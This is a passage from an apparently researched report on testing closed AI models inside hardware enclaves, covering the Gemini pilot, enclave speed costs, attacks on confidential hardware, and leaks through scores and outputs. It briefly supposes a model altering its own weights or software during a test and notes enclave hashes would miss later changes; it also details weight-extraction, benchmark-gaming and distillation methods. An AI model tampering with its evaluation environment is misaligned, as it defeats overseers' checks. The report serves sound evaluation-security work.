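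The percentages are relative to unprotected inspection, which was already slow. For the second model, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 2.168 seconds with the tool and the protection on, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could use the slow method only for the layers under study. Even a fivefold slowdown would be acceptable for many evaluations, since they process far less text than a public service does.

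Because GLM-5.1 is public, this test covered the engineering but not anyone's willingness to take part. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may consider even the size of a model's weights sensitive. Such a developer would be hard to persuade to let outsiders record activations from every layer.

### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

Google announced on 27 August 2026 that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI is a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. OpenMined supplied PySyft to manage the process.

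Google's description of the model as "frontier-class" is generous, since Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and had been generally available for over a year. Its weights and the prompts were still secret, however. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had no real secrets to protect and so did not reach this milestone.

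AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that measures how often a model responds harmfully to requests in 12 categories. The prompts covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Secrecy matters because a developer that knew the prompts could train its model to refuse them and leave it just as willing to answer similar ones.

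The whole test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts the main memory and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Google's software ran the model there and communicated with the other programs through channels inside the machine.

From this description, readers can estimate an upper limit on the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had not published. If all the weights were in the graphics chip's memory at once and each took up two bytes, as is common, the model has at most 40 billion weights. Google presumably did not mind revealing this limit for an old, inexpensive model, but it might mind for a new one.

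### Who read the prompts and what came out

AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the prompts and the model's replies. Its staff then graded the replies. AVERI therefore handled the prompts in readable form, but Google was not supposed to see the prompts or the replies.

In the general design in Trask and colleagues' technical report, by contrast, the enclave grades the answers itself and sends the evaluator only overall figures. AVERI's version is more useful for research because the evaluator can read the replies and find out what went wrong. Google also gave up little by allowing this, since anyone who uses Gemini through the ordinary interface gets full replies. But as a result, the pilot did not test automatic grading with hidden code, one of the harder parts of the general design.

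None of the partners published a score. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, which summarises AVERI's own account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few quantitative ones. The technical report does not give the number of prompts or the duration of the test.

Even less is public about the Singapore evaluation. It came after AVERI's and used the institute's own private prompts, which were meant to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report describes neither the grading nor the results.

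The evaluations show that three organisations could agree on the method and make it work with real secrets. They provide no public evidence about how safe Gemini is or whether a private test gives a different score from a public one. The technical report describes no check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. A simple check would have been to send some unimportant prompts to both models and compare the answers, much as NIST does when a company submits face recognition software.

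Nobody outside the project has published a review of how well the protection worked. Half of the technical report's 30 authors, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation, and the rest work for the other partners. AVERI has some financial independence. Brundage said it took no payment for the work, and its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, although several of them, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free.

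### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues describe several ways in which the partners departed from their own design. The most important was in the software that runs the model. Gemini depends partly on Google's own versions of standard functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not read all the code, and the enclave could not restrict all of it to the approved list of functions. AVERI had to trust that the remaining code would not misuse the prompts.

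The operating system was another weak point. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody without the key can compile the source into an identical file. Huawei's inspectors had a similar problem, and they also lacked a validated build process. The published hashes at least let AVERI check that it had the same release as other customers.

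Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running software that would keep secrets from the company. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft and NVIDIA, which checked the enclave, owned neither the model nor the questions.

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup, but the technical report does not explain why. One likely reason is that the usual alternative was worse. Had AVERI used Google's ordinary interface, a badly configured log could have leaked the prompts. Inside the enclave, a leak would probably have required a serious security flaw or someone at Google deliberately writing code to leak them. The prompts were also replaceable. MINT Research notes that MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve sets so that it could rotate its prompts. A leak would be more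 serious for a government agency testing for knowledge of a secret weapon design.

Isaac and colleagues, who announced the project for Google, write that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That would fairly describe the full design, but it overstates the protection in the pilot, where Google could not easily have seen the prompts and would have taken a large risk by trying.

Google risked much less because the weights stayed in its own cloud, in an enclave running Google's operating system and model software, and the evaluators received only text. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a developer will accept an enclave on its own premises, but not that it would send its weights to an independent custodian or a rival's cloud.

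Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. This seems too optimistic, because the enclave calculates its hashes as it loads the software. To detect a later change, it would have to be measured throughout the test.

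### Has anyone tested the harder case?

In the harder case, an outside researcher studies a closed model on a private test set and is not allowed to see either. None of these trials did this with real secrets.

| Trial | Hidden from the researcher | Assets that were really secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on biology questions | The weights and the questions | None |
| Search of training data | The training documents | Some of the documents |
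| Inspection of GLM-5.1 | The weights, under the design | None known |
| Gemini, by AVERI | The weights | The weights and the prompts |
| Gemini, by Singapore | The weights | The weights and the prompts |

The 2024 trial's procedure came closest, since the researcher could work entirely from mock versions. But it was for someone affiliated with one of the two organisations, not an outsider who needed permission from both.

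The parties in AVERI's evaluation came closest to those in a custodian arrangement. Google owned the model, MLCommons controlled the prompts, and AVERI was independent of both, although its representatives had helped develop AILuminate's hazard categories and grading criteria. But MLCommons let AVERI read the prompts and relied on its discretion, as in any ordinary collaboration, so the enclave had to hide the prompts only from Google.

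The same three organisations could test the harder case by having MLCommons put its prompts straight into the enclave and AVERI send only code, which Google and MLCommons would both have to approve. The grading would also have to run inside the enclave, because AVERI could not read the replies without learning a lot about the prompts. AVERI would then be in the same position as the university group that wants to reword a private benchmark, and would find out how much it could learn from the scores alone.

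### Lawyers and code reviewers as the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced hardware speed as the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation. They do not report how long the agreements or the review took for the Gemini evaluations, or how much the enclave slowed Gemini down. For the slowdown, they cite a general figure from NVIDIA.

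Earlier work at OpenMined supports the conclusion. In the 2024 trial, the human steps took over 20 times as long as the computation. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* is a case study by someone who led OpenMined's PyGrid platform, based on interviews and workshops with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. It found that collaborations struggled even when the protection worked as intended. Participants had trouble interpreting the technical guarantees, and it was often unclear how the system would enforce the rules they had agreed on.

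The case study proposed a shared workspace where staff without technical training could see what a piece of code would do with their data, discuss it and vote on whether to allow it. People in the 2024 trial wanted something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates.

All this evidence comes from people who were building the technology, and none of it includes the hours that lawyers and reviewers spent. Still, it fits SafeInsights' timetable, where reviews also take far longer than the analysis.

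Computing requirements could become a bigger problem with larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many machines with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name a setup with many machines as their next goal. Pour Demain's test suggests that eight chips are enough for a model with 744 billion weights, but it did not involve several machines or a developer's private software.

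Some of the human work should get easier with practice. Two organisations can reuse a legal agreement, and once a developer has approved an evaluator's grading code, the same code can run on new questions. Reviewing the developer's code is harder to speed up, because companies constantly change the software that runs their models. An evaluator would have to review every relevant change or, like AVERI, agree to leave some of the code unread.

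## Measured speed and known attacks on confidential hardware

Google published no timings for its Gemini pilot, but other researchers have measured how much an enclave slows language models. The slowdowns range from about 1% to over 100%, largely because only some of the researchers used software adapted for enclaves.

### What slows a model down

A protected graphics chip calculates at almost full speed. On NVIDIA's B300 chip, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the multiplications that make up most of a language model's work at 99.8% of normal speed. Both work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, the industry's name for hardware enclaves. But a whole language model running under protection still produced 13% to 27% less text in the same time, mainly because the machine has to encrypt traffic between the graphics chip and the main processor. Each encrypted transfer is slow to start, and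 transfers often have to wait for one another.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the speed of the same machine with protection on and off. Protection raised the time to send one instruction to the graphics chip from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simplified model that sent about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Replaying a recorded sequence of instructions cut the slowdown to 4%, but Pour Demain's inspection tool could not do this.

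Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the graphics chip works on the next one. The hardware's confidentiality protection makes the chip wait for each copy to finish. With the standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models, this protection made a model with 8 billion weights produce 34% to 39% less text on one B200 chip. Asad and Grunseid then used a modified version that handles the copying separately. With that version, a model with 72 billion weights produced a median of 1.2% less text across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% less in the worst case.

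The slowdown also depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion weights on one H200 chip. The delay between tokens rose by as much as 74% with small batches and by as little as 35% with large ones. Tinfoil (2026) measured a rise of about 1% with adapted software, about 30% without it, and over 100% when the chip had few requests. A custodian can usually avoid the worst case by sending many test questions together.

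In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on an H100, the chip Google used. They found that confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 15% for the model with 7 billion weights and by 17.5% for the one with 30 billion, and they suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines.

Switching between models causes a bigger slowdown, because the machine has to encrypt each model's weights on their way to the graphics chip. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped several models in and out of one H100. The unprotected machine got through 45% to 70% more work than the confidential one. A custodian could avoid most of this slowdown by finishing all its tests of one model before loading the next.

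### Many chips and many machines

Frontier models need several graphics chips that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between up to eight of them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that protection reduced the output of a model with 397 billion weights by 1% to 7.5% on B300 chips. NVIDIA has an interest in a low figure, but Asad and Grunseid measured a similar loss of about 3% for a model with 229 billion weights on eight B200 chips.

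The loss depends on how engineers divide the model among chips. If several chips split each layer, they have to combine their results at every layer, which creates a lot of encrypted traffic. In one test of this setup, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Another method spreads the model's "experts" over the chips and has each chip do the remaining calculations for different requests. With this method, the loss for a model with 397 billion weights fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew over the same range.

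Those tests used answers of only 256 tokens. Most of the traffic that causes the slowdown occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the percentage loss is smaller for longer answers. With eight chips sharing each layer and the recommended settings, the loss was 14% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. A multiple-choice test would therefore slow down by a larger percentage than an essay test, though it would still finish sooner.

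Some evaluators also want to train a model further, for example to remove its safeguards. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training on four protected chips took 8.68 times as long on average as training without the protection. The slowdown is much smaller on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 10% to 13% for ordinary training on eight B200 chips, and Tinfoil measured a loss of 18% to 32% on Blackwell.

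Much less is known about models that need several machines. Enabling protection blocks the usual direct route between graphics chips in different machines, so data has to go through both machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections among 72 chips in one rack. This could put off the problem for all but the largest models.

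### A worked example

Suppose a custodian wants 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone need

$$\left\lceil \frac{1000}{183} \right\rceil = 6 \text{ chips}.$$

A server with eight chips has 1,464 gigabytes, which leaves 464 for the text the model is processing. One server is therefore enough.

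The speed has to be a guess. Asad and Grunseid's server produced about 2,500 tokens per second with the 229-billion-weight model, and between 195 and 867 with the 397-billion-weight model when prompts were long and answers short. Assume 1,000 tokens per second without protection. The test needs 50 million tokens, so it would take 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours. If protection reduces the speed by a fraction $s$, the time becomes

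$$T = \frac{50{,}000}{1-s} \text{ seconds}.$$

| Loss of speed | Where the figure comes from | Total time | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Asad and Grunseid, eight chips with adapted software | 14.3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 7.5% | NVIDIA's worst result | 15.0 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 27% | Yin and Wang's worst result | 19.0 hours | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| 39% | Asad and Grunseid, one chip with standard software | 22.8 hours | 8 hours 53 minutes |

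Asad and Grunseid measured a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection on. At that speed, loading the weights would take about five minutes, compared with about 20 seconds at the unprotected speed. Schambach and colleagues found that attestation takes just over a second.

Even in the last row, the test finishes within a day, whereas legal agreements and code review can take weeks. The example assumes that the model fits in one server. At two bytes per weight, the model would need at least 11 chips, and so two servers, and these measurements can't be used to estimate the speed of a two-server test.

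### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that involve attaching a small device to a server's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for the attack in *TEE.fail* (2026) from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at around $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, as Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A stranger on the internet would have neither this control nor physical access to the machine, but the company hosting it has both.

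The researchers obtained the private keys that Intel machines use for attestation, even from machines with every security update. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, and extracted secret keys from software running inside an enclave on AMD's latest server chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust despite its nonsensical contents.

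If an attacker forged the report, the developer would check the signature and the hashes, find nothing wrong, and send its weights to a computer whose operator could read them. The attacker could buy a server, extract its key in private and use it to impersonate an enclave elsewhere, so the stolen key would not have to come from a machine in the custodian's building.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. They expect the problem to last for the foreseeable future.

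The companies' position is at least consistent. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, explains that the design has always relied on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. But many customers bought enclaves because they did not want to trust the host. AMD does sometimes do more than it promises. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists AMD's fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that also required physical access.

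### Attacks through software

A dishonest host may be able to attack an enclave without physical access to the machine. In 2026 researchers disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's chips that let a malicious cloud company read an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A custodian could reject reports from Milan chips, but this helps only if it learns of the flaw before an attacker uses it.

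Other attacks infer secrets from what the host can observe, without breaking the encryption. HyperTheft extracted a model's weights this way in 2024, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. TDXRay, a more recent study of Intel's enclaves, traced which parts of memory a protected machine was using. AMD responded to TDXRay by describing such techniques as known behaviour outside the protection its own chips offer, and advised programmers to write software that reveals less.

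Setup mistakes can expose an enclave without any new attack. Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can normally enter a protected machine and read its sensitive data. They designed their system to prevent this.

Researchers may find more flaws in the graphics chips too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's protection as proprietary, highly complex and hard for outsiders to inspect. A short list of published attacks on such a system is weak evidence that it is secure.

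### Why the building matters

If someone with physical access can defeat an enclave, the developer and the test owner need to know where the machine is and who can open it, which ordinary attestation does not show. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular chips known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. These remedies make a forged report from an unknown server much less useful, but they work only if the organisation is honest and guards the building well. The enclave still protects against remote intruders and careless or curious staff, so it makes a trustworthy custodian safer but cannot replace one.

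| Where the machine stands | Secret the host could steal | Host's likely motive | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer | The questions | A better score | The developer could stop a test that was going badly |
| With the test owner | The weights | Money, or pressure from a government | A small organisation may have poor physical security |
| With a cloud company | Both | Usually weak, unless it competes with the developer or owns part of it | A government could compel it to help |
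| With a neutral body | Both | Weak, if its funding is independent | It would have to pay for strong security |

For an ordinary private benchmark, it makes sense to keep the machine with the developer, because the test owner's risk is smaller. The developer has the strongest motive of any host to steal questions, but a test owner with a reserve set, such as MLCommons, could replace stolen questions, while a developer cannot undo a leak of its weights. The test owner could also compare scores on used and fresh questions of similar difficulty, where a large gap would suggest a leak.

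That arrangement is much less suitable for hazardous questions. A government agency might insist on keeping the machine in its own building, but then the developer would have to trust the government with its weights. Both would find a neutral body easier to accept. That body could keep the machine under its own lock in a cloud company's guarded data centre, so that neither the body nor the cloud company could easily tamper with it alone.

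A cloud company may be the easiest host for a developer that already runs its model there, because the weights would not have to move to a new building. The test owner would still have to consider the company's ties to the developer.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a way for frontier developers to run models on infrastructure belonging to cloud companies and other businesses. The company has also published a design for running secret models in customers' own data centres, which it says lets customers process sensitive data without sending it to the developer. A developer that sold its model this way would find it hard to argue that a well-guarded neutral custodian was too risky. But the customers would physically control the machines, a situation that Intel and AMD exclude from their promises.

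## What the released results can give away

Even an enclave that works perfectly can leak, because the results it releases contain information about the secrets inside. The developer learns a little about the questions from every score, and the evaluator learns something about the model from every reply. Either side can also submit code that deliberately copies protected material into its output, for example by writing test questions into a log file. Both risks depend largely on how much information the output can hold.

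### How much fits in a report

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong. The number of correct answers can take 1,001 values, so one score carries at most

$$\log_2(1001) \approx 10 \text{ bits},$$

where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the test itself consists of yes-or-no questions, the answer key holds 1,000 bits, and nobody can work it out from fewer than about 100 scores. Someone who starts with no idea of the answers will usually score close to 500. A typical score then carries only about 6 bits, and the realistic minimum is closer to 170 scores.

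The questions take up more space than the answers. If each question is a few sentences long, or 300 bytes, 1,000 questions fill 300 kilobytes. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that ordinary compression shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and a language model can compress it to about a tenth. The whole test could therefore fit in 30 kilobytes, which a program free to write its own report could release in a single run. A program that could release only a score would have to get chosen questions wrong on purpose. This would pass on 10 bits per run, so releasing the whole test would take about 24,000 runs.

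A terabyte of weights would fill a million reports of one megabyte each. Compression also helps a thief here, who can compress the weights far more than a company running the model would and then repair the damage with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16 times, with a loss of only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. Their upper estimate is 100 times, but for large models they measured how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not how well a restored model performs. If the terabyte stores each weight in two bytes, a thief would need between 10,000 and 62,500 reports at these compression rates.

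The test set is therefore much easier to leak than the model's weights. Leaking the weights would take 10,000 unusually large reports, which a custodian would probably notice, but a single report of that size could reveal every test question.

### Recovering answers from scores

In 2017 Whitehill entered a Kaggle contest to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories, and recovered the complete answer key from about as few scores as this arithmetic allows (*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, 2017). Contestants gave a probability for each category, and Kaggle reported their log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct category.

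Whitehill explains the trick with two scans. A contestant gives categories A, B and C probabilities of 13.5%, 36.8% and 49.7% for the first scan, and 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.1% for the second. The log-loss then depends on the correct categories as follows.

| Correct category of first scan | Second scan is A | Second scan is B | Second scan is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
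| C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores differ, so a score of 3.00 means the first scan is A and the second is B. Whitehill eventually did this with six scans at a time, giving the categories of the unsolved scans equal probabilities so that those scans added a known amount to the score. Recovering the whole key took 98 submissions, or about 20 days at Kaggle's limit of five a day. Whitehill reached fourth place out of 848 without training any program to read scans. He fell to 225th when Kaggle ranked contestants on a larger set in which three-quarters of the scans were new.

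A fixed list of standard measures, like MORF's, would not have prevented this, because log-loss is a standard measure. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes a similar weakness in AUC, another common measure. It recommends adding noise to the scores, limiting submissions and not reusing questions in later contests.

### Raising a score without improving the model

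An AI developer in an enclave test cannot see the questions, so it would have trouble using an answer key. But it can still adjust its model in whatever ways raise the score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version, in which a contestant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the combined answers would be about 57% correct on those questions and no better than guessing on new ones. For $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, this false improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

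Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. If $s_t$ is the error rate of submission $t$ and $R_t$ is the number released, then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a step $\eta$ of 0.01, the released error rate can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. From any other submission, the submitter learns only that it was not good enough. The largest possible error in the released best score now grows roughly as $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26, compared with 10 for $\sqrt{k/n}$.

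The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents even less feedback, telling them only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that received full scores.

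The guarantees are weak for tests of ordinary size, though. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements on 5,000 questions, and their basic formula then guarantees with 95% confidence that the last improved score is within 4.7 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the margin is 10.5 points. The actual errors in their experiments were at most 1.9 points, and they cite studies of image benchmarks and more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little harm from ordinary reuse. A custodian should not rely too heavily on this evidence, because a developer whose sales depend on a score may be more willing to game the test than the average contestant.

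Reporting several scores at once makes the problem worse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that the Ladder works because there is only one best score to beat. If a test reports scores for many topics, many more submissions can have the best score on at least one of them. For a fixed number of topics, the number of questions needed for reliable results grows with $\log k$. Once the number of topics is a large enough multiple of $\log k$, the number of questions needed grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

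Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this on results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted rules that sent each question at random to one of two models, and combined the rules by majority vote. In principle, a developer could do this without reading the questions, because a rule can pick the model using a hash of the question's text. When the leaderboard released topic scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every topic, in 95% of trials the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard released only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials.

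Allouah and Duchi do not know how often ordinary development causes this problem. Their attack needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Under NIST's limit of one submission every four months, even 2,048 submissions would take nearly 700 years. The limit has to apply to the whole organisation, because otherwise a developer could enter through several subsidiaries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, under the Ladder, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

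### The reusable holdout and differential privacy

The Ladder is less useful to researchers who are not trying to beat a record. The university group that wants to reword a private benchmark's instructions needs to know when a rewording lowers the score, and the Ladder would hide that. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method that suits this group better.

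The group would first run each rewording on public practice questions. The custodian would run it on the private questions and compare the two scores. If they differed by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, the custodian would return the practice score, so the group would learn only that the private score was close to it. If they differed by more, the custodian would return the private score with noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget. The custodian would stop answering once the budget ran out.

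In theory, the number of requests can grow exponentially with the number of private questions, as long as the number of large differences stays below roughly the square of the number of questions. But the theorem requires about 55 million questions for a custodian to answer 100 requests, allow for 10 large differences and keep every answer within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. The method may work well with far fewer, but the theorem would not guarantee this for a custodian with 1,000 questions. The custodian would also reach the limit on large differences quickly if the practice questions were easier than the private ones.

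Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one item in the data. If $T$ and $T'$ are two versions of a test that differ in one question, the limit requires that, for every possible result $r$,

$$\Pr[\text{result} = r \text{ on } T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{result} = r \text{ on } T'].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that replacing one question would barely change the probability of the result, so the result reveals little about that question. One question can change a percentage score on $n$ questions by at most $100/n$ points, so the custodian can meet the limit by adding random noise with an average size of $100/(\varepsilon n)$ points. For 1,000 questions and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 0.1 points, much less than the margin of error from having only 1,000 questions.

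Each score needs more noise as the custodian releases more of them, because the $\varepsilon$ values add up. To keep the total at 1 over 100 scores, the custodian must use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for each, which raises the average noise to 10 points. That would hide most of the differences researchers want to measure. Breakdowns by topic also become less accurate, since a score for a topic with 50 questions needs an average of 2 points of noise even if the custodian releases it only once.

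Even a one-bit report can reveal the exact answer to one chosen question, so limiting a report's length does not prevent this. Differential privacy would, but it does not hide what the test as a whole is about. It also does little to protect the weights, because every reply depends on them.

### What outputs reveal about the model

Some outputs expose part of the weights directly. Before a language model chooses a token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these scores to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

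The last layer multiplies a list of $h$ numbers, $g$, by a table of weights, $W$, to produce the scores:

$$z = W g.$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same $h$ patterns. Someone who collects more than $h$ lists can count the patterns to find $h$, and then reconstruct $W$ in a mathematically equivalent form. OpenAI's interface released only the highest scores, but users could work out the rest because it also let them raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues also found gpt-3.5-turbo's $h$, a measure of the model's size that OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

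The attack recovers only one layer, but evaluators who record activations could use similar algebra. If they have both the numbers entering a simple layer and the numbers leaving it, they can solve for the layer's weights. The recordings would have to be at least as large as the layer, so limiting their total size would help.

Ordinary text can give away more of a model's skill than token scores do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this skill to copies of the original model. Training on the improved model's scores for the most likely tokens recovered 12% of the improvement, training on its scores for all tokens recovered 56%, and training on text it had written recovered 96%.

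Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A September 2026 advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI names six Chinese companies and describes the extraction of billions of tokens, including models' written reasoning.

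Reasoning is valuable because it shows how to reach an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a model with about 3 billion weights on the outputs of commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on full reasoning. Reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored 11% without it and 12% to 16% with it. Training on summaries of the reasoning was less effective than training on the full text. Highly compressed reasoning may also be less useful to weaker models, according to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026).

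A single test would yield fairly little training material. Ten thousand answers is a tenth of the 100,000 examples that *Ring-Zero* (2026) used for distillation, and less than 0.1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. If the model is already on sale, anyone can buy similar answers through the ordinary interface. Developers have more reason to worry about unreleased models, reasoning they normally hide, and versions without safeguards.

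Very short outputs might also be valuable. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model send a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, depending on the set. But most of this gain came from having another try. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most sets and better on one set of competition mathematics.

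### Rules a custodian could apply

| Rule | What it makes harder | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Limit submissions per organisation | Tuning to the test; working out answers | A mistake in the code may take months to correct |
| Round scores to a whole percent | Hiding data in the decimals | Small differences disappear |
| Release only clear improvements | Tuning to the test | No information about changes that made things worse |
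| Add random noise | Learning about any one question | Repeated scores and small subgroups become unreliable |
| Use fresh questions for the final score | Benefiting from earlier scores | The test owner must write more questions, and results are harder to compare over time |
| Release no free text | Copying out questions; distillation | Nobody can read the wrong answers |
| Have a person review each release | Unexpected tables or files | A wait of days or weeks |

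Rounding is the least burdensome of these rules. A number with 15 digits can carry about 50 bits of hidden data, while a whole percentage can carry fewer than 7. The researcher loses little, since the margin of error on 1,000 questions is usually larger than one percentage point. But rounding to a whole percent does not prevent tuning. Blum and Hardt's attack works whenever the rounding step is no larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a test of $n$ questions, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

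A submission limit restricts researchers less if it counts only runs on the private questions. The custodian could allow unlimited practice on public questions, so that researchers can fix most mistakes before using one of their private runs. The limit should still include private runs that crash, because even a crash can reveal something about a question.

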